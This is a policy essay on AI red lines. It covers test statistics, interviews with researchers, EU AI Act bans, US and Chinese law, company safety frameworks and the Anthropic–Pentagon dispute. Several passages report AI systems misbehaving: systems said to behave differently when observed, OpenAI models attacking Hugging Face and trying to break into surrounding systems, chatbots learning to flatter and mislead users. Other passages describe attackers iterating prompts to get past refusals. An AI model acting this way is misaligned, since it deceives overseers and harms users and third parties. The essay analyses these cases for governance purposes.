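A more serious weakness is that whoever is bound by the rule also decides what is authorised. A company could authorise a million copies on any machine it rents, and somebody who runs a downloaded model at home has authority over both the model and the computer. Lawmakers could cap the number of copies, but to choose the cap they would have to weigh the benefits of large fleets of agents against the risks. They would do this once, in advance, as is intended for a red line.

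### What a clean test result can prove

Suppose testers give an agent 3,000 independent chances to copy itself without authorisation, and it never does. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3,000, or roughly e^(−3,000*p*). This falls to 5 per cent when 3,000*p* is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. At that rate, ten million conversations a day would produce 10,000 violations a day.

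The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But an agent that crossed the line once in every 3,000 conversations would still pass the test more than a third of the time, and would then commit over 3,000 violations a day. To lower the upper limit to one violation a day, testers would need about thirty million trials without a violation. If the threshold is one violation, a single violation in testing is enough to show that a system fails.

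The trials also need to be independent. If the 3,000 trials are thirty scenarios, each worded a hundred ways, and the agent behaves consistently within each scenario, the test is closer to thirty trials, and the ceiling rises to about 10 per cent.

Researchers are looking for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer trials. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, and use the pattern among the riskiest queries to predict what will happen at larger volumes. Their forecasts held across up to three orders of magnitude, which would let a test of 3,000 queries forecast behaviour over about three million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers so that rare outputs appear often enough to count, then corrects the estimate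 for the steering. Such methods improve the estimate, but they still leave a small chance of failure, and a red line allows no failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that even OpenAI's simulation of realistic use loses resolution once events become rare enough.

All these figures assume that real use resembles the test, which isn't true when people deliberately search for failures. If a prompt succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker can also change the prompt after each failure, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that small changes to the input can shift the probabilities. Once an attacker finds a prompt that works nearly every time, anyone who receives it can use it, even if the failure rate in ordinary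 conversations is below 0.1 per cent.

Testers can search for failures deliberately. If skilled people try for months to make the system cross the line and fail, that is better evidence than thousands of ordinary conversations, but it depends on the testers being at least as inventive as everyone who comes after them. The system may also behave differently when it is being observed. Participants at the Athens Roundtable said that advanced systems had already done this. If so, running more trials without a violation may show only how the system behaves in tests.

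For self-replication, the software around the agent can provide better evidence than the agent's record. If that software holds the only credentials for starting new copies and blocks a twenty-first, the agent's response to a clever prompt matters much less. Inspectors can examine the software, and engineers may even be able to prove formally that it enforces the cap, which the World Economic Forum calls the gold standard. The proof would cover every possible prompt, which sampling cannot do, but it would not cover a flaw in the underlying computer or an employee whom the agent persuaded to help. No comparable barrier exists for weapons advice or for C's image, because there the output itself is forbidden.

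### What AI researchers said about red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asking about red lines for AI systems that do AI research, a harder subject than copying. They invited 182 people, found through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, and held the interviews in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

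The participants disagreed about red lines, although 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample was not random, most of those invited did not take part, one author alone developed the categories for analysing the transcripts, and an AI model sorted participants into positions for the charts. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response" from developers or governments, so a participant could support one without wanting to prohibit anything.

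Concrete thresholds may stop matching the danger they are meant to prevent. This worry is strongest for a red line on self-improvement, because self-improvement comes in degrees. One participant pointed out that ordinary software already improves AI in small ways, as when a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, makes a model run faster. The worry is weaker for a line on copying, because an inspector can at least count the copies. The Beijing statement and the Global Call put copying and improvement into one sentence, and drafters would do better to separate them.

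A researcher at a leading company thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules, and others expected enforcement to require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Many participants also expected companies to keep their most capable research systems for internal use. If they are right, a rule that applies only before public release would miss the systems that matter most, so the redraft says "release or run".

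The participant who feared drawing lines too early also thought that lines drawn too late would be useless when people needed them. Another participant expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. No drafting technique removes this problem, but an expiry date or a scheduled review would limit the damage from a badly chosen threshold.

Field and colleagues conclude that researchers preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research, to fixed thresholds. Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, but only five clearly preferred it to thresholds. The two also work together, since the redraft depends on logs that someone outside the company can read. But without a prohibition, a regulator that learned of ten thousand unauthorised copies would have no rule to enforce.

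### Who should bear the burden of proof

If tests cannot establish that a system will never cross a line, whether it may be released depends on who has to prove what. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators before release, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants do. He accepted that "safe" was too vague a requirement and proposed that developers should at least prove that their systems will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as replicating themselves. Regulators would immediately withdraw from the market any system that crossed such a line.

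This proof usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The OECD site's essay concedes that developers of current language models probably could not produce one, because they don't understand the models' internal workings well enough to make high-confidence predictions. If they did, the essay adds, the analysis would probably show that the models cross the lines, since developers train them to imitate people and people do unacceptable things. The essay argues that the required level of safety nevertheless depends on what humanity needs to protect itself, not on what developers can currently achieve. Nuclear regulators, for example, require very low failure probabilities even from an operator who does not yet know how to design a plant that meets them.

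There are good reasons to make developers prove that their systems are safe. They know most about their systems, profit from them and can choose to delay release. If regulators had to prove danger instead, any gap in knowledge would favour release, and proof of an irreversible harm might come only when the harm occurred.

The comparisons are of limited help, however. Nuclear engineers can calculate how often a plant will fail from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for a language model. Russell also cites medicines, but regulators approve drugs after trials on a few thousand patients, which have the same statistical limit as 3,000 clean conversations, and then watch for rare side effects once the drug is on sale. They accept this because they are weighing a drug's benefits against its risks, and a red line forbids that weighing.

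A requirement that no current system can meet is a ban on current systems, and its supporters should defend it as one. Some of them partly intend this. The World Economic Forum's article, to which Russell contributed, calls for red lines that are hard enough to comply with that developers must go beyond simple output filters. But a line that forces better engineering may not be the one that prevents the most harm.

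The case for putting the burden of proof on developers is strongest where they could meet it by changing what surrounds the model. A company can already show that its permission software caps the number of copies of an agent, even if it can't explain the model inside, so not understanding the model is a poor excuse for releasing an agent without a cap. When a red line forbids an output, the developer may have to remove the model's ability to produce it. Whether that is worth doing depends on how grave the harm is and how much useful work the model could no longer do. For weapons that could kill millions, it seems justified to withhold a model until its developer can show that it stays within the red line.

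The case of B's image app is harder to decide. B cannot prove that no request will ever produce a sexual image of a real person, but it could refuse to edit photographs of people, or A could train a model on data without nudity. The first restriction would prevent people from using the app to tidy up a family photograph, and the second would make it harder for adults to create lawful erotic images. Lawmakers who insist on proof would be deciding that protecting D is worth those losses.

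## Which AI practices does the law already prohibit?

Most government rules on general-purpose AI are not legally binding. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected from twenty jurisdictions are in binding law. The main binding prohibitions are in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which originally banned eight practices. Two more bans, on sexual images, apply from 2 December 2026. Texas, the US Congress and China have also adopted prohibitions, each based on a different principle.

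### The eight original bans

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how it interprets each ban. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

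| Practice | What Article 5 prohibits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Lawful persuasion |
| Exploitation | Distorting behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation | Uses unlikely to cause significant harm |
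| Social scoring | Scores for behaviour or personality that lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to disproportionate treatment | Justified treatment in the context that the data came from |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Helping a human assess verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Face scraping | Building face-recognition databases by untargeted collection of images from the internet or CCTV | Targeted collection |
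| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Biometric sorting | Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Live identification | Identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement | Searches for certain victims, suspects and threats |

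Seven of these bans apply to both the companies that market a system and the organisations that use it. The ban on live identification applies only to use, so a company may still sell the equipment to the police. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to read its workers' emotions breaks the law even if the chatbot's terms forbid it. The chatbot's provider often can't know where each customer uses it, so the European Commission expects the provider to forbid the banned use in its terms and to act when it learns of a breach.

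The EU AI Act does not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market, or systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 5, which lists the banned practices. Giving away a system whose purpose is a banned practice is therefore still prohibited.

### How the ban on manipulation works

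Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists several conditions that must be met for the ban on manipulation to apply. The system must use either "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or somebody else.

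Suppose a bank's chatbot invents a deadline to make customers move their savings into a risky fund. The false deadline is a deceptive technique. If it rushes customers into a transfer they would otherwise have refused, it has distorted their behaviour, and losing their savings is a significant harm. Praising the fund would be lawful persuasion. If a shop's chatbot used a false deadline to sell a €3 phone case, the harm would be too small for Article 5, although consumer law may well forbid it.

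The hardest condition to prove is usually that people would have decided differently. One customer's word is weak evidence, but companies often run experiments that would provide better evidence. If the bank showed the deadline to half its customers and they moved their savings three times as often as the others, an authority that obtained the results could show the effect on the group without examining each decision. The ban covers distorting the behaviour of "a group of persons", so this evidence should be enough to meet the condition.

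Subliminal techniques may be harder to define than they seem. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission understands them as covert techniques that bypass a person's rational defences. But the ban also covers people who know about a subliminal technique and still cannot resist it, so the category depends on whether people can resist the technique as well as whether they notice it.

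The word "purposefully" also makes the ban harder to apply. A chatbot trained to keep people talking might learn to flatter and mislead them without anyone intending it, and its provider could argue that nobody manipulated anyone on purpose. The European Commission evidently expects the ban to cover at least some of these cases. It gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques, and expects the provider to prevent this before release through design, safeguards and restrictions on use. The ban itself contains no exception for a provider that fails to do so.

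The prohibitions exclude some research. A developer may test manipulative features in the laboratory before release, and scientists may study how people respond to subliminal stimuli, provided that they follow research ethics and other laws. The exclusion ends when the developer puts the resulting product on the market.

### Sexual images without consent

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds two bans to Article 5, one on sexual images of people who have not consented and one on child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council, which represents national governments, added them in March 2026 with "nudifier apps" in mind, and the European Parliament proposed its own ban on intimate images at the same time.

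The campaign group AlgorithmWatch supported the change. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that existing EU law on online platforms mainly deals with how such images spread, and so does little about the tools that make them.

The table gives the wording of the ban on intimate images clause by clause and applies it to the image C made of D.

| Wording of Article 5(1)(ba) | What it means for D's image |
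|---|---|
| "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" | The ban can bind both the company that offers the app and whoever uses it professionally |
| "of an AI system that generates or manipulates" | It covers B's app, but not clearly a model that A supplies on its own |
| "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" | A lifelike image counts, but a cartoon of D does not |
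| "of an identifiable natural person's intimate parts," | Somebody must be able to recognise D, and a picture of D in a swimsuit is generally outside the ban |
| "or of an identifiable natural person engaged in sexually explicit activities," | A sex scene counts even if it shows no intimate parts |
| "without that person's freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" | D's silence is not consent, and neither is agreement given under pressure |
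| "for that generation or manipulation" | D's consent to the original photograph is not enough |

This wording settles some of the grey area around a "recognisable real person". Lawmakers required the person to be depicted realistically, but not the setting, so a lifelike image of D on the moon would count. They excluded physically impossible bodies as well as cartoons. The headless body with D's distinctive tattoo is still arguable, because it is realistic and the tattoo may make D identifiable.

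A face swap may be harder to classify. If C puts D's face on an existing pornographic photograph, the better interpretation is that the app has generated a new sexual image of D. The permitted edits that the lawmakers mention, such as a new background or sharper contrast, do not change who is in the picture. A literal reader could still argue that the swap is exempt, because under the new Article 5(1b), altering an image does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of anybody's intimate parts nor changes the sexual activity shown.

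The ban on child sexual abuse material uses the definition in a 2011 EU directive and has no exception for consent. Where national law recognises a "without right" defence, police may generate such material for an investigation, and testers may use a system to check whether it complies with the ban. Without that defence, B's staff could be committing a crime when they test their own filter.

### What the new bans require of A and B

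The European Union's Omnibus explicitly leaves providers free to develop models that can make sexual images, so Article 5 does not prohibit the capability itself. A company breaks Article 5's ban by marketing a system, or putting it into service, under either of two conditions.

A system can be prohibited because its intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. If B sells an app for undressing people in photographs, a warning to "use responsibly" will not exempt the app. B could sell a tool for making erotic images of real people only if it had a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

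The other condition covers general tools, such as a photo editor. B breaks the ban if its editor, without significant technical modification, makes the forbidden images as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and B lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The lawmakers list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching a model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on victims' reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

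If C gets one image out of B's well-protected editor after hours of trying, B probably has not broken the ban. B probably has broken it if the same method works for anybody and B does not fix it after D reports it. If C retrained the model inside the app to remove its refusals, that would probably count as a significant modification, and B could fairly say that the outcome was not its doing.

A's position depends on what it supplies. If A runs its own image website, it is a provider, like B. If A only licenses a model to B, then B puts the system on the market, and A can argue that a model alone is not an "AI system". The boundary between model and system matters most when A publishes its model's weights together with software for running them. A would then have supplied something close to a finished system, and it could not retrieve downloaded copies. The lawmakers allow for this by making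 the duty to correct misuse depend on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source. A could meet a duty to clean its training data more easily than a duty to monitor its users.

For deployers, the ban applies only when they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses B's editor and accidentally gets a nude image has not broken it. The Act excludes private use, but the European Commission says that criminal activity is never purely personal, so C may count as a deployer where national law makes the image a crime.

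These rules treat AI systems differently according to their purpose. A nudifying app without consent checks is unlawful however well it works or however much money it makes, as a red line requires. A general image editor may stay on sale even if its safeguards occasionally fail, which is closer to a risk limit. Lawmakers accepted some risk to people like D to preserve the editor's other uses, but left victims free to use other remedies under national law.

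### Intent, takedown and forbidden content

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, makes liability depend largely on intent. It prohibits developing or deploying a system that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also prohibits developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes. B's photo editor has many purposes, so the deepfake ban would not cover it, even if B knew that customers abused it and had not added a filter. The Act would probably also not cover a chatbot that learned to encourage self-harm because dark conversations kept users engaged, whereas the EU's ban on manipulation allows an authority to rely on a system's effect.

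Texas's approach protects developers from liability for what other people do with a general tool and gives them a clear rule to follow. But intent is hard to prove when a company has not put it in writing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days to correct a breach before the attorney general may sue.

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Neither rule would stop B's app from making D's image or C from keeping it privately. If C posted it, D could have it taken down without suing anyone or proving anything about the app's design. But D would have to find the image first, and might have to repeat the process for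 each new upload.

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in 2023, prohibit providers of services to the public from generating certain content, including incitement against the state, obscenity and false information. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* notes that providers must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. This puts the burden of proof on providers, as many advocates of red lines want, but the prohibited content includes political speech.

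A 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee requires at least 90 per cent of sampled answers to be acceptable and requires models to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions they should refuse. A service can therefore pass testing while still producing prohibited content.

China has applied a similar method to services that simulate a human companion. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that prohibited encouraging self-harm and manipulating users' emotions, and barred providers from making dependence a design goal. The EU's ban on manipulation requires proof of a distorted decision and significant harm. A ban on designing for dependence could apply to a companion app before any user had come to harm, but an official would have to decide when an engaging product becomes manipulative.

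### Fines and the enforcement record

Authorities have been able to impose fines under Article 99 of the AI Act since 2 August 2025, six months after the first bans began to apply. The maximum for a prohibited practice is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, which it is when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies, so if B had a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €140,000. A fine of that size may not deter someone who can close one nudifying app and open another.

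The European Union's Omnibus extends a similar concession to somewhat larger companies (small mid-caps), but the concession does not cover fines for prohibited practices. The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office sole power over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. National authorities supervise most other systems, probably including B's app if A and B are separate companies. D can complain to them without hiring a lawyer.

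The Omnibus's preamble reviews problems in applying the Act but cites no fine, order or court ruling under Article 5. An authority may still have acted, since the preamble is not a register of cases. But the preamble also mentions that governments were late in setting up the national authorities, so those authorities have had little time to build up a record. Until a court considers the boundaries discussed above, such as what "purposefully" means, they depend on the Commission's non-binding views.

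Regulators have punished some of the same conduct under older law. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for scraping photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition database. Clearview replied that it had no customers in the EU and that the EU's data protection law did not apply to it. The AI Act now bans this practice, with a higher maximum fine, but a larger fine is no easier to collect from a company with no European assets.

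### Do the exceptions empty the bans?

The strongest criticism concerns police use of live face recognition in public places, which Amnesty International and other civil liberties groups wanted banned completely. Article 5 instead allows it when it is necessary to find certain victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in sixteen kinds of serious crime, including drug trafficking and sabotage. Critics argue that a city has to install the cameras and software before it can use these exceptions, and that a system installed for rare emergencies soon becomes available for ordinary uses.

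The ban's limits add to this concern. The ban covers only real-time identification, so police can search recorded footage the next day without breaking it. It also does not cover national security. For example, the European Commission says the Act does not apply when an intelligence agency hires a private operator to run live face recognition for gathering intelligence.

Defenders of the compromise reply that the exceptions carry conditions that earlier law did not spell out. Police must target a particular person, assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours and stop if it is refused. They must also notify regulators of every use. A country must pass its own law before its police can rely on any exception. Without such a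 law, the ban on police use of live face recognition applies in full.

This reply shows that the ban is not empty, but not that it is still a red line. Once a country has passed the necessary law, its police can apply for permission to use the exceptions. How strict this system is depends on judges, who will usually hear only the police side of an urgent request. National regulators must report annually on how the police use the exceptions, and a count of refused requests would be the best evidence of whether the safeguard works. A police force that breaks the rules may not face a fine, because each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

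Other exceptions depend on a single word. The ban on crime prediction applies only to predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality, so a police force might try to avoid it by adding one relevant fact, such as an earlier arrest. An employer might likewise call emotion monitoring a safety measure to avoid the ban on it. The European Commission requires the added facts in crime prediction to be objective, verifiable and directly linked to criminal activity. It also points out that most systems that escape a ban through an exception count as high-risk, so they must follow rules on testing, data and human oversight.

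The high-risk rules offer less protection now than when the Commission cited them, because the Omnibus postponed them for stand-alone systems, including emotion recognition and police uses, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems for public authorities that are on the market by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. In the meantime, an employer that scans factory workers' faces for distress on safety grounds is bound mainly by data protection and employment law.

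## What holds companies to the red lines they set themselves?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does not ban any capability, so the limits on models that can break into a power grid or help design a virus come mostly from the companies that build them. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including some from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, signed commitments that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* describes as voluntary. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

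Each company agreed to publish its thresholds for intolerable risk and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The signatories chose their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have crossed them. No authority can penalise a company for breaking the promise.

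### From intolerable risks to capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" capability threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It covers only severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

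For a High model, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, and it must halt development until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises, but the chief executive or an appointee decides and may accept any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

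The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July has four thresholds, which cover models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, models that could replace the rare experts needed to make new ones, models with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and models that could automate the work of top research teams. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do.

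What Anthropic thinks developers should do and what it plans to do itself can differ a good deal. If a model could help a well-resourced team create a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks its developer should be able to argue convincingly that even such a team could not steal the model or reliably get past its refusals. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. Under the 2025 version of its policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead.

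The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, Google prepares a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before Google releases the model. For models that could speed up AI research, Google extended this review to large-scale internal use.

All three companies take their rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Google has written that its adoption of its measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Such clauses make some sense, because one company's safeguards achieve less when the same ability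 is available elsewhere, but they also let the least careful developer weaken everyone else's limits.

### Did OpenAI halt at the Critical threshold?

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI attributed the pause to the evidence about Astra and to an attack in July by other OpenAI models on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At publication, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

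OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. In tests, it had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

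So OpenAI slowed down but did not halt completely. It continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls, and on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating, it restarted the large training run. OpenAI argues that it had put new security requirements in place by then, and the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. It also offered evidence that they worked. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests meant to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra never did.

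OpenAI probably kept to the wording of its promise, which requires little. OpenAI can end the halt by writing down a standard, and the framework does not require it to publish that standard in advance or have anyone else approve it. The 2025 version gives examples of safeguards only for High models, and in it OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. The September announcement applied the 2025 thresholds and did not mention a new version. OpenAI was therefore deciding what safeguards a Critical model needed while it was preparing to release one.

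ailabwatch had pointed to this weakness when the framework came out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the framework as better organised than its predecessor but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. In the Astra figures, a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent means that about one hostile request in twelve got past the model itself. OpenAI also runs classifiers that look for cyber abuse and can restrict risky accounts, so fewer should get past the whole system, but the framework sets no maximum acceptable rate.

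The company did delay research, and it estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the work being monitored. It also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate tasks. These are signs that it took a risk limit seriously. But a red line on the capability would have kept Astra off the market however good its safeguards were.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

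Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, an early version required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outgrew its safety procedures. The third version, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of the policy institute GovAI, calls this version the policy's most significant update so far.

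Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. If one pauses while the others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore promises only what it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do, and commits to the stricter measures only where it can be confident that its competitors are taking them too. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also told reporters that it acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

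Critics reply that the old promise was valuable because it was unconditional. One of them recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold the company to account. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it has broken its commitments, and that some now consider every such commitment by an AI company worthless.

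The collective-action argument is a good one, but Anthropic faced the same problem from rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it would pause and others would not, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before that situation occurred, which makes its next promise hard to rely on. If every developer accepts the argument, none will pause, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did.

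One gain is that Anthropic now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models and aims to have independent experts review them. Another is that a company that admits it will not pause alone misleads fewer people than one that hides the same plan. But the reports are meant to explain whether the risks of training or releasing a model "are justified by their corresponding benefits", and a red line rules out weighing risks against benefits.

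The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic and other companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, whatever anyone else did. Anthropic could answer that it is free to redraw its thresholds, and nobody has the authority to decide whether that answer is good enough.

### A supplier's limits and a military customer

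On the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was under pressure to drop the two limits in the company's contract with the US Department of War, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court's account, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

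On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic's model, Claude, was a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she found the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that the statute in her case, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", did not cover a supplier that openly enforces the terms of its contract.

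The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The statute at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates how it works, and that the supplier's motive does not matter. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term, not for its opinions.

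The majority had a practical worry. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the restrictions had already stopped Claude from performing tasks that government users requested, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation. Commanders do need to know whether a system will work, and there is a democratic argument that elected governments, not software companies, should decide what their armed forces may lawfully do. However, the department could have met both concerns by buying from another supplier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, and that Congress had passed the law to address threats like foreign sabotage.

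A supplier that writes a limit only into the contract has to detect violations, which is hardly possible on a classified network. If it trains the limit into the model, the limit works without monitoring, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling the government may treat the model as a security risk and stop its contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the contract. Those limits apply only to Claude, and the department can turn to a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses", so a red line on mass surveillance needs a law that binds the government.

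### Which promises now have legal force?

California was the first American state to make AI companies' safety frameworks legally enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use, and to follow it. A developer that breaks its own rules therefore breaks state law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and protect employees who raise concerns.

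But SB 53 lets companies decide what their rules say. A developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law might punish a company that ignores a pledge to pause but not one that openly withdraws the pledge first. A $1 million penalty is also at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any developer the framework duty covers.

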